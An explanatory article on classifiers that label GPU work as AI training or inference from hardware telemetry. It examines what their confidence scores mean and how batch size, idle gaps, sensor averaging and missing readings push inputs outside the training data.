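# When a classifier's confidence cannot be trusted: checking telemetry against the training data

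## What does a telemetry classifier see, and what does its score mean?

A telemetry classifier is a program that labels the work running on a computer from readings the hardware reports about itself, such as power draw, memory use and temperature. People build one by recording known kinds of work, fitting a statistical model to those recordings, and then applying the model to recordings of unknown work. Most such models return a number with the label, such as "training, 0.93". Under some conditions, users can fairly read this number as the chance that the label is right. They can't read it that way when the input comes from a kind of work that nobody recorded. The model still returns a number for that input, and users can't tell from the number alone whether the work is of a recorded kind.

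A well-documented example involves graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that separates AI training from everything else a GPU might be doing. During training, a program uses data to adjust a model's internal parameters, called weights. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot's users.

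Interest in telling training from inference comes mostly from regulation. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a United States executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some proposed international agreements would restrict very large training runs but not inference. Enforcing such rules requires someone who can check what the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a setting in which an operator declares the work on a GPU and a verifier who does not trust the declaration has to confirm it by measurement.

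Inference runs data forward through the model once. Training also runs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text. But power is measured per second, not per word of text, so a GPU serving requests at full capacity may look as busy as one that is training. In a sweep over batch sizes (the number of examples processed together), some inference readings fell within training's range. Rahman and Tajdari therefore use how the readings change over time as well as how high they are.

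### From nine counters to 166 features

A monitor looks at the last 30 seconds of a job that has been running on a GPU for a few minutes. Once a second, it gets nine readings from NVIDIA's management library, NVML, for a total of 270 numbers: how busy the compute units are, how busy the memory is, how much memory the job occupies, power draw, temperature, the clock rates of the compute units and of the memory, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the machine. None of these numbers contains the model's weights, data or code, which is a large part of the appeal for a cloud provider that does not want to look into its customers' work. Polling the counters also does not measurably slow the job.

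NVML's power readings seem sound, at least on the one desktop machine where they were compared with a smart plug at the wall. Over 3,698 paired seconds of ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that NVML reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The typical error around that line was a sizeable 38 watts, and the result may not hold in a data centre, but NVML's figure did track the power the machine drew.

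A window is a fixed stretch of readings that the classifier treats as one input. Rahman and Tajdari extracted features from windows of 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Their main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their readings.

The classifier receives 166 features, each a single number computed from the window, rather than the 270 numbers themselves. Plain statistics such as the mean, spread, extremes and percentiles make up 117 of the features, thirteen for each of the nine signals. Another fifteen measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier, for utilisation, memory use and power. The remaining 34 include the ratio of power to utilisation, the slope of memory use, the strength of any regular rhythm in the power draw, and the fraction of the window in which the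 processor was idle.

The classifier sees only the 166 features, so two quite different jobs with the same feature values must get the same score. Sampling once a second also cannot properly resolve a pattern that repeats more often than every two seconds, and many training steps are shorter than that. A 5-second window provides only 45 readings from which to compute the 166 features, and it is too short to compare readings 20 seconds apart. Even so, accuracy hardly depended on window length in these tests (98.15% at 5 seconds against 98.21% at 30), so the short windows evidently carried enough information for the jobs in the collection.

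### How a forest arrives at a probability

The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether mean power exceeds 310 watts. The answers lead each input to an end point, or leaf, which holds the training examples with the same answers. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees. They also tried three other kinds of model, and the next best, a different tree-based method, reached 98.14%. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted features, reached 89.81%, so combinations of features evidently matter.

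The trees differ because their construction is random in two ways. The *Ensembles* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used open-source machine learning library, explains that each tree grows from its own random sample of the training set, and that the procedure considers only a random subset of the features at each question. The GPU classifier sets the size of that subset to the square root of the number of features, rounded down, which is 12 out of 166.

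To score a new window, the forest sends it down all 400 trees. In each tree it lands in one leaf, and the tree's output is the fraction of training examples in that leaf that belong to the class "training". The forest's probability is the mean of those fractions, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier* page:

P(training) = (1/400) × (sum over the trees of the training fraction in the leaf reached)

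If the forest had five trees instead of 400, with leaf fractions of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the score would be their mean, 3.5/5, or 0.7. In the original random forest of 2001, each tree cast one vote for the class it predicted, so the score would have been 4/5, or 0.8.

In practice, the two methods often give similar scores. Rahman and Tajdari set no limit on tree depth and required only that each leaf hold at least two examples. The trees therefore keep splitting until most leaves contain almost entirely one class, so most trees return a value close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.9 then means that about 360 of the 400 trees placed the window in a leaf where nearly all the training examples belong to the class being scored. Some of those leaves may hold only two windows, and those two may be neighbours from the same run that share half their readings.

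Class weighting also affects the score. The collection has more training runs than other runs, so the researchers had the software weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. If windows divide between the classes as runs do, a leaf with six training windows and four others gives a score of 0.6 by plain counting and about 0.48 after weighting. The score is therefore calculated as if training made up half of all work.

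For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari propose a chain of two forests. The first uses all the features to separate machine-learning work from other computing. Windows that it labels as machine learning go to the second, which separates training from inference. The second forest receives no absolute levels of power, memory or clock rate, so that it cannot memorise the characteristics of particular chips. If the first forest mislabels a rendering job as machine learning, the second will still score it, even though it learned only from examples of training and inference.

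### The recordings behind the classifier

The collection has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 for data centres. The paper gives differing counts of distinct workloads (19 outside machine learning in one place, 16 in another), so the number of runs is a more reliable measure of the collection's size.

| Category | Runs | What the runs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 446 ordinary runs, from small image classifiers to language models of 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs; 421 runs that the researchers disguised on purpose |
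| Inference | 352 | 264 with language models, 49 of image classification, 39 of other kinds such as speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering and video processing, 34 of an idle GPU, 14 miscellaneous |

The runs total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes each, which is equivalent to one GPU running for five minutes or eight GPUs for about forty seconds. Real training runs can last for weeks. A collection of short runs contains a lot of startup activity and little data from days into training, which probably affects features such as temperature or the slope of memory use.

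Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge several other gaps. They did not run multi-user inference serving, data-processing pipelines or predictive analytics, which they list as notable workloads in real data centres. No run used more than eight GPUs or more than one machine, whereas the largest current models can need more. Every chip was an NVIDIA product released since 2020. Leaving out multi-user serving seems the most awkward gap, since chips that answer many people's requests at once are very common in commercial data centres.

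The headline accuracy is 98.21%, give or take 0.84 points, on 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs (the other eight were too short to use). The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated. They kept all windows from a run in the same group. Otherwise, overlapping windows could have appeared in both the training and test data, and the forest could have scored well by recognising runs it was trained on. The training data could still include another run of the same job, perhaps on another chip, so the figure measures accuracy on new runs of familiar kinds of work.

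The 98.21% figure also applies to a particular mixture of runs. The paper presents it as a baseline for undisguised work, but 1,396 runs is nearly the entire collection, and the abstract attributes the figure to the whole corpus, including disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% for new undisguised runs on known GPU models. When they trained a classifier only on ordinary work and tested it on unfamiliar jobs, holding out every run of one job at a time, the average was 97.6%. This small drop is encouraging, although the average could hide a few jobs on which the classifier does badly. They also tested the classifier on GPU models that were not in the training data.

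The mixture of classes also affects how many alarms are correct. On held-out runs, the classifier caught 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else, and 97.39% of its alarms were correct. At a site where only 50 windows in 1,000 are training, a classifier with the same two rates would flag about 49 of those 50 and about 29 of the other 950. Only 63% of its alarms would be correct, even though the classifier is unchanged and every window is of a familiar kind.

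### What a score of 0.9 means

Confidence is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, so with two classes it is never below 0.5. If P(training) is 0.9, the label is "training" and the confidence is 0.9. If P(training) is 0.2, the label is "not training" and the confidence is 0.8.

Whether a confidence of 0.9 deserves to be read as nine chances in ten is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, give the usual definition. A classifier is calibrated if, for each class j and each probability p that it can produce,

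P(the true class is j | the classifier assigned j the probability p) = p

The condition after the bar contains only the classifier's output, so calibration concerns only the average over all windows that receive the same score. A tree might give 0.25 to the windows in two leaves that receive equally many windows. If 10% of the windows in one leaf are training and 40% in the other, the tree is perfectly calibrated at 0.25 but wrong about each leaf. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that a classifier can even ignore its input. One that answered "training, 0.62" to every run in the GPU collection would be calibrated there, because 62% of the runs are training, but it would be useless. A stricter standard requires the probability to be right for each input, but it is very hard to achieve.

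Calibration in the usual sense is easy to check with labelled data. One sorts held-out windows into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its windows that really are training, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide describes. Rahman and Tajdari call their output calibrated but publish no such comparison. High accuracy is not a substitute, since a model can label nearly everything correctly and still give badly exaggerated probabilities. A forest's scores can err in either direction. In scikit-learn's example, a forest is underconfident and rarely gives scores near 0 or 1, because averaging over many noisy trees pulls the result inwards. Shaker and Hüllermeier found the opposite in artificial data with few features and heavily overlapping classes, where forests with default settings gave scores that were too extreme. The GPU classifier has many features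 and unlimited depth, and someone would have to measure which way its scores err.

Suppose somebody collects 100 held-out windows that the forest scored at 0.9, looks up the labels, and finds that 90 are training and 10 are not. The score is then calibrated at that level. For another window from the same source with a score of 0.9, and nothing else known about it, the fair odds that it is training are nine to one.

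Then a window arrives from a server that is answering several hundred users at once, and it too scores 0.9. None of the 100 windows came from such a server, so the count of 90 in 100 is no evidence about servers like this one. If the site runs them all day, the monitor might gather another 100 windows that score 0.9, none of which is training. The observed frequency of training at that score would then be zero instead of 90%, even though the forest is the same. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because calibration is always defined over some population of inputs, and the population has changed.

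A classifier's training distribution is the population its training examples came from. For the GPU classifier, that population depends on which jobs the researchers chose to run, on which chips, for how long, and how many times. An input is out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that this population never, or almost never, produces. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others include familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or setting. The busy server is running inference, a class with 352 runs in the collection, so it would not count as out-of-distribution under the narrow usage. The broad usage is more helpful for deciding whether to believe a score.

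*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the corresponding task formally: an ideal monitor outputs 0 for every input drawn from the training distribution and 1 for every other input. The monitor's output depends only on where an input came from, and the classifier may still label an out-of-distribution input correctly. For example, the forest might well be correct to call the busy server "not training", but the user would have no measured error rate for that label.

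Standard calibration does not fix this. It uses held-out data to fit a second, much simpler model, called a calibrator, that converts raw scores into corrected ones. Because the raw score is the calibrator's only input, a window from an ordinary training run and a window from the busy server that both score 0.9 get the same corrected score.

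## How do extreme batch sizes and idle gaps change the readings?

The nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari use do not include batch size. Two servers may run the same program on the same kind of chip, one answering a single request at a time and the other answering 400 together. The monitor can tell them apart only by the batch size's effect on power draw, memory use and timing. Idle gaps show up more directly, because power falls when the processor stops working. But even if every reading in a window with gaps is ordinary, the window can have feature values that no recorded job produced.

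### Batch size and arithmetic intensity

A GPU has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can calculate with them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. At low intensity, the compute units spend most of their time waiting for data. At high intensity, the speed of the compute units limits the program, and the chip usually draws more power.

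One layer of a neural network is enough to show how intensity depends on batch size. A layer of width d turns a list of d numbers into another list of d numbers by multiplying it by a d × d table of weights. Each of the d² weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example, so a batch of B examples needs 2Bd² operations. The chip reads d² weights and Bd inputs, and it writes Bd outputs. In a 16-bit format every number occupies two bytes, so the traffic comes to 2(d² + 2Bd) bytes, and

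intensity = 2Bd² / (2(d² + 2Bd)) = Bd / (d + 2B)

The formula assumes that each number crosses between memory and the compute units only once, which real programs don't quite achieve. The table applies it to a layer with d = 4096, on an imaginary chip that can perform 900 trillion operations and move 3 trillion bytes per second. At 300 operations per byte, this chip would spend equal time computing and moving data.

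| Batch size | Operations | Bytes moved | Intensity | Shortest possible time | Share of peak arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million | 34 million | 1 | 11 microseconds | 0.3% |
| 256 | 8.6 billion | 38 million | 228 | 13 microseconds | 76% |
| 4,096 | 137 billion | 101 million | 1,365 | 153 microseconds | 100% |

Increasing the batch from one example to 256 multiplies the work by 256 but adds only about 12% to the time, because nearly all of the time is spent fetching weights, which the whole batch shares. Past the balance point, time grows almost in proportion to the batch. Intensity levels off and cannot exceed d/2, which is 2,048 here. A batch of 40,960 is ten times as large as the last one in the table, but its intensity is only about 43% higher.

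For a language model, B in this formula is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go through the layer together, which may be very different from the number of requests. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the two phases of answering a request. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and in the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time. A single request with a 4,096-token prompt therefore has B = 4,096 during prefill and B = 1 during decode, which covers the whole range of the table.

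For this layer, a training run and an inference server with equal B would have the same intensity, even though training does more arithmetic. The backward pass adds two multiplications, one to compute gradients for the inputs and one for the weights. Both involve matrices of the same three sizes as the forward pass, so both have the same intensity.

To test how often such look-alikes occur, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations that did no training on an H100 NVL, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Of these, 101 (35.3%) fell within the intensity range of training. The 286 included 115 of prefill, 95 of image classification with convolutional networks, 30 of decode, 19 of image classification with transformers, 18 with numbers stored in fewer bits, and 9 that ran only the forward half of a training job. The convolutional networks entered the training range as their batches grew, while the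 image transformers were in it at a batch size of one. Prefill in a 32-bit format matched training almost exactly. Decode stayed limited by memory because the chip has to fetch the stored results for all earlier tokens at every step.

The researchers picked these configurations as corner cases, so 35.3% does not estimate how often everyday inference resembles training. The result is an example of class overlap, where examples of different classes look alike in a region inside the training range, and not of unfamiliar inputs. If intensity were the only feature, more recordings of the same jobs would only confirm that both classes occur in that region, and a well-calibrated score would stay near the middle. Separating the classes requires another feature, such as the rhythm of the readings. When an input is unfamiliar, recording more work of its kind can fix the problem.

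### How batch size shows up in power, memory and timing

An extreme batch size makes an input unfamiliar when it produces a combination of readings that the training examples don't cover. For example, a very large model serving a single user might nearly fill the memory while drawing little power. If the training recordings only include large models that were kept busy, that combination is new to the classifier, even though a full memory and a low power draw are each common.

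Someone who knows the energy used but not the prompt and output lengths can't work out the batch size. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, each producing ten tokens of output. Batching cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.31 with 512 tokens of context, but by only 1.17 with about 4,000. The whole batch therefore took about 2.5 times the energy of one request with the short context and nearly 14 times with the long one. The formula above suggests that this is because a long prompt already keeps the compute units busy, so fifteen more prompts add almost as much energy as they would use if run separately. Output length also affects the reading. For a small language model with a batch of 16 and the long context, going from 10 to 512 output tokens raised the energy of the whole batch from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules.

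Memory use is a little more informative, because a training program stores intermediate results for every example in the batch, but the relationship is uneven. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, trained simple networks of many sizes at a fixed batch size of 32 and found that memory use rose in sudden jumps with flat stretches between them. If memory responds to batch size in a similar way, one increase may leave the reading unchanged and the next may change it a lot. They also point out that the same training task can use markedly different amounts of memory on different GPU models. A reading of 30 gigabytes may therefore correspond to several batch sizes, depending on the job and the chip.

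In a busy commercial server, batch size keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which the serving software adds and removes requests at every step. Each new prompt also brings a short burst of prefill, which draws more power than decode. A training job tends to repeat nearly the same step, so its power draw has a regular rhythm, whereas the changing mix of work in a server spreads its power fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies. In the paper's simulated power traces, inference had more power than training in the relevant frequency band but about a tenth as much contrast between peaks and background. This difference looks promising for telling the two apart, but it comes from a simulation, and the GPU collection has no multi-user serving data to check it against.

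### What "GPU utilisation" measures

The GPU utilisation counter usually can't distinguish a batch of one from a batch of 4,096. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* page defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the past sample period during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) were executing. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. If each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, the counter reads 100% for both batch sizes, even though the batch of one uses only 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

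The A100 is an older data-centre GPU whose compute units are grouped into 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs). In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) used an endless loop to show that a job occupying just one of them can register as 100% utilisation. They preferred SM activity, a counter in NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software that takes account of how many SMs are active. Over ten days in 2024 they recorded 7,399 jobs on a university cluster, and half of them averaged below 5% SM activity. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) makes the same criticism of the standard counter, which doesn't measure how well a kernel uses the chip's various resources.

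Several other percentages are also called utilisation, and a classifier trained on one will run on another without raising an error. Occupancy, for example, measures how many groups of threads are active in each block. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) describes a kernel that kept 7.6 groups active on average. This is 12% of the hardware's limit of 64, but 95% of the eight that the kernel's need for registers and other resources allows. Both percentages are correct, and a table of readings may not show which one it contains.

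"Memory utilisation" is just as ambiguous. NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of time that the GPU was reading or writing its memory. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the share of memory that is occupied. An 80-gigabyte chip that holds a 70-gigabyte model and has no requests to answer would score 0% by NVIDIA's definition and 88% by the paper's. A site that changed its monitoring software could switch from one definition to the other with no change in its work.

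### A window with idle gaps

Suppose that a GPU draws 600 watts when it works and 100 watts when it doesn't, and that it spends a fraction f of a window idle. The mean power is then

600(1 − f) + 100f = 600 − 500f

When a quantity takes only two values, its standard deviation is the difference between them times √(f(1 − f)), which here is 500√(f(1 − f)). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, a measure of fluctuation. It is one of the classifier's features, and Sencan and colleagues used it to measure how unevenly supercomputer jobs use their GPUs.

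| Idle fraction f | Mean (watts) | Standard deviation (watts) | Deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 (5 of 30 seconds) | 517 | 186 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 250 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Every reading in these windows is either 600 or 100 watts. If the training examples include steady jobs at 600 watts and idle GPUs at 100, an alarm that checks readings one by one will never go off. The windows with gaps may still be unlike any in the training data. A smaller job might draw a steady 350 watts, so a mean of 350 would not be unusual, but a mean of 350 with a standard deviation of 250 may never have occurred. Detecting such combinations requires testing several features together.

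Other features can change abruptly. When f goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean falls by 100 watts while the median drops from 600 to 100. Some features also depend on the order of the readings. With f = 0.5, the GPU might run for 15 seconds and then idle for 15, or it might switch every second. Both windows have the same mean, deviation and percentiles, but they differ in two other features the classifier uses. The correlation between each reading and the one before is about 0.9 in the first window and close to −1 in the second, and the number of switches is 1 in the first and 29 in the second.

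Idle power on real GPUs is not always 100 watts and can depend on whether a program is loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs in an academic cluster once a second for 31 days. In one example, an NVIDIA L40S drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but inactive, and about 35 watts after the program ended. If a classifier's only examples of idleness come from GPUs with nothing loaded, the pauses inside a live job would therefore differ from its training data.

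Such pauses are common. Lei and colleagues counted a pause only if compute and memory activity stayed below 5%, and data traffic below 1 gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. In jobs of two hours or more, these pauses took up 19.7% of the time a program was loaded. For training jobs, the share was 13%. According to the table above, even a five-second pause would raise the ratio of deviation to mean from 0 to 0.36 in a 30-second window.

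Idle gaps mostly have innocent causes. In serving, requests come in bursts, and the GPU sits idle between them with the model loaded. These pauses accounted for 48% of the energy used by long-running serving jobs on the academic cluster. When the researchers replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Qwen and Azure, the share ranged from 7% to 65%. The replays used one model and one type of GPU, so the range is a rough guide to commercial serving, but it suggests that no single amount of idleness is normal for a server.

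Training jobs pause when data doesn't arrive in time. In *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) mention badly configured disks and inefficient caching as causes of slow input preparation, and they traced some stalls to network card settings. Lei and colleagues found a transfer between the GPU and the rest of the machine just before 48% of pauses, and network storage traffic just before 17%. Many training programs also stop now and then to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which they can resume after a crash. Many of the short runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection may well have ended before their first checkpoint.

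Some scientific programs leave the GPU idle for stretches by design. LSMS, a physics code, uses the GPU only to invert matrices and does everything else on the main processor. *Minos* (2026) shows that an AMD MI300X running LSMS stays near 170 watts most of the time, with occasional bursts above the chip's rated power. Among 118,276 jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, Sencan and colleagues found that 14.11% had a recorded GPU utilisation of 0% throughout. They had only one reading every ten seconds, so a few of these jobs may have used the GPU briefly between readings.

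A low reading by itself therefore means very little. Chen and colleagues call low GPU utilisation meaningless unless one can match it to what the application was doing at the time, and a monitor that reads only hardware counters doesn't have that information.

### Short gaps and slow power readings

Each power reading is an average over a period whose length varies, although the table treats each one as belonging to a single moment. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, worked out the averaging periods for more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by running a load that switched on and off at a controlled rate and comparing the readings with those expected from different periods. On the A100, a new reading appears every 100 milliseconds but covers only 25 of them, so the sensor misses three quarters of the run. In one test, the reported power for repeated runs of the same short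 program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. On the newer H100, the default reading is an average over one second.

The difficulty remains in later work. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's more immediate reading, available since 2023, still updates only about ten times a second. Vellaisamy and colleagues found one-second averages too slow for short bursts of decoding, so they used a separate counter of total energy. AMD's chips have similar delays and smoothing, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026).

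When idle gaps are shorter than a second, the averaging can determine what the classifier receives. If a job works for half a second at 600 watts and then rests for half a second at 100, a one-second average is always 350 watts, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0. A 25-millisecond average is nearly always close to 600 or 100. If the monitor polls at random moments, the ratio is about 0.71. If its polls are synchronized with the job, each one catches the same phase and the ratio is again 0, but with a mean of 600 or 100. Rahman and Tajdari pooled readings from A100 and H100 chips, so the fluctuation features in their collection probably don't measure quite the same thing on every chip.

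The averaging period can also change while a system is in use. Yang and colleagues found that, on most GPUs in the two generations before and alongside the H100, the standard power reading was averaged over one second before March 2023, over 100 milliseconds under one driver version, and over one second again afterwards. A routine driver update could therefore have moved a site's windows out of the training range even if the jobs stayed the same.

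The sensors also have an error of about 5% in either direction, so a GPU that draws 600 watts may read anywhere from 570 to 630. NVIDIA's documentation listed an error of 5 watts. Each card's error is nearly proportional to its power draw, so it has little effect on some features. If a card reads 5% high, its mean and deviation are both 5% too high, and their ratio is unaffected.

### Missing readings that look like idleness

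The processor does no work during an idle gap, but it may have been running at full load during a gap in the data. Software that cleans the data can make one look like the other. Suppose a GPU works steadily at 600 watts and the monitor loses 15 of the 30 readings in a window. If the software replaces the missing readings with zeros, the mean is 300 watts, the deviation is 300 watts and their ratio is 1.0, the same as for a GPU that is idle 80% or 90% of the time. If it repeats the last good reading, the result is right for this job, but the same method would hide a real stop. If it drops the missing readings and joins the rest together, the mean is right, but the reading five places back may now be ten seconds old, which distorts the features that depend on timing.

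Hardware faults can also make readings vanish. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines seven incidents at a German computing centre in which a GPU lost its connection to the rest of the machine. In the five with complete records, temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no warning before some or all of the GPU's readings disappeared. The monitoring software may keep delivering readings for the machine and its other GPUs, so the incomplete output can be mistaken for ordinary noise. The evidence is thin, and because the researchers dated each failure by the drop in the number of readings, the failure and the disappearance were almost bound to coincide. Their system also collected data only every ten minutes, so the study can't show how often a once-a-second monitor loses a few readings. It does show why monitoring records should include the number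 of readings received as well as their values.

Frozen counters and changed units cause a different kind of error, because the window looks complete. A counter that sticks at 600 watts gives a ratio of 0 even if the job stops and starts. NVIDIA's management library reports power in milliwatts, while its command-line tool reports watts. A missed conversion therefore makes the mean 1,000 times too large but leaves the ratio unchanged, so a check on fluctuation alone would not catch it.

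Readings that the hardware already provides can distinguish most of these faults from idleness. A powered GPU never draws 0 watts, so a zero in the power column almost certainly stands for a missing value, whereas a zero in the utilisation column could be genuine. A chip that has really gone idle will cool down. The energy counter that Vellaisamy and colleagues used is a stronger test on the GPUs that have one, because its running total doesn't depend on how many power readings the monitor received. Over 30 seconds, a GPU working steadily at 600 watts uses 18 kilojoules, while one that is idle for 80% of the window uses 6 kilojoules. Subtracting the total at the start of the window from the total at the end separates the two cases, even if half of the power readings are missing.

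## Why does confidence fall on some unfamiliar inputs and stay high on others?

An unusual batch size, idle gaps or lost readings can all produce a window unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's score for such a window may move towards 0.5, stay at 0.95 or rise to almost exactly 1, depending on how that type of model extrapolates beyond the training range and which features are unusual.

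### The score depends on a ratio

Even a perfect two-class classifier would have this problem. Suppose somebody knew exactly which windows each class produces, and how often. The density of a class at a point x, written p(x | class), measures how closely that class's windows crowd around x. If windows from training and from other work are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(training | x) = p(x | training) / (p(x | training) + p(x | other))

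The score depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change it. If one class is more common than the other, each density must also be weighted by its class's share of all windows. This weighting changes the score, but the overall size of the densities still cancels out.

The table applies the formula to three windows. The last column also allows for a kind of work nobody recorded, which produces one window in a million and has a density of 0.1 at each of the three points.

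| Density under training | Density under other work | P(training) | Chance that the window is of the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00005% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 99% |
| 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 | 95% |

The first two windows get the same score, although the first is almost certainly familiar work and the second almost certainly isn't. The third gets a high-confidence score of 0.9, but it is very probably of the new kind too. A two-class classifier has no term for a new kind of work, so it computes the score as if the window belonged to one of the recorded classes. Calculating the last column requires the sizes of the densities, which can't be recovered from their ratio.

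### Ambiguity and novelty

A score near 0.5 can therefore mean that the classes overlap at this point (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the input is new (epistemic uncertainty). Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate both with a network that reads handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and even a reader who has seen millions of digits can't be sure which it is. A picture of a shirt isn't ambiguous, but the network has learned nothing about shirts.

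*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) includes an ambiguous image of a 6, to which a network gave a probability of 0.495 of being a 6 and 0.491 of being a 5. The network had been trained on that image, so novelty can't explain the low confidence. The look-alike readings in the batch-size sweep are ambiguous in the same way.

A classifier needs more recordings to handle novel inputs and a better feature to handle ambiguous ones, so someone who sees only its confidence score can't tell which to look for.

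### Four models beyond their data

In practice nobody knows the densities, so a classifier has to estimate its score from training examples. Different types of model tend to agree where examples are plentiful, but they can disagree outside the range of the examples because no data constrain them there.

The table shows four made-up models with a single feature, mean power. All four were trained on readings from small desktop cards that drew between 20 and 180 watts. The reading of 1,000 watts comes from a much larger chip. The reading of 180,000 is an ordinary 180 watts recorded in milliwatts.

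| Model | P(training) at 180 | at 1,000 | at 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.98 | practically 1 | practically 1 |
| ReLU network | 0.73 | 0.9999 | practically 1 |
| Kernel machine | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model in the table is

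P(training) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05(x − 100)))

The total, 0.05(x − 100), is called the log-odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of 4 to 0.98. The total has no upper or lower limit, so a reading far enough from 100 always brings the probability close to 0 or 1.

This extreme answer can even be correct by Bayes' rule. Suppose that power follows a bell curve in each class, with a standard deviation of 20 watts and a mean of 110 watts for training and 90 watts for other work. The ratio of the two densities then gives exactly the logistic formula above. A reading of 1,000 watts lies 44.5 standard deviations above the training mean and 45.5 above the other. Neither class would ever produce it, but its density under training is still about 3.5 × 10^19 (e^45) times as high as under other work.

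The answer is also very sensitive to the assumed curves. If other work has a standard deviation of 25 watts instead of 20, its density falls off more slowly and is much higher than training's at 1,000 watts. The result from Bayes' rule then changes from near-certain "training" to near-certain "not training".

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is a neural network whose units each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum or zero, whichever is larger. As long as no unit's output switches between zero and non-zero, the whole network computes a single linear formula. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

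The network in the table has log-odds of 1 at 180 watts, and they rise by 0.01 with each additional watt. If no unit switches after that, they reach 9.2 at 1,000 watts, so even a gentle slope at the edge of the data eventually leads to near-certainty.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this. In any one region, the score of class k is v_k · x + a_k, where v_k is a list of weights and a_k is a constant. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

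P(k | αx) → 1 as α → ∞

where αx is the input with every feature multiplied by α.

The proof follows αx along a straight line out from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region can't return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

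α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The class whose score grows fastest leads every other class by a gap that increases in proportion to α. Its probability is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum is over the other classes, so it tends to 1 as α grows. The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

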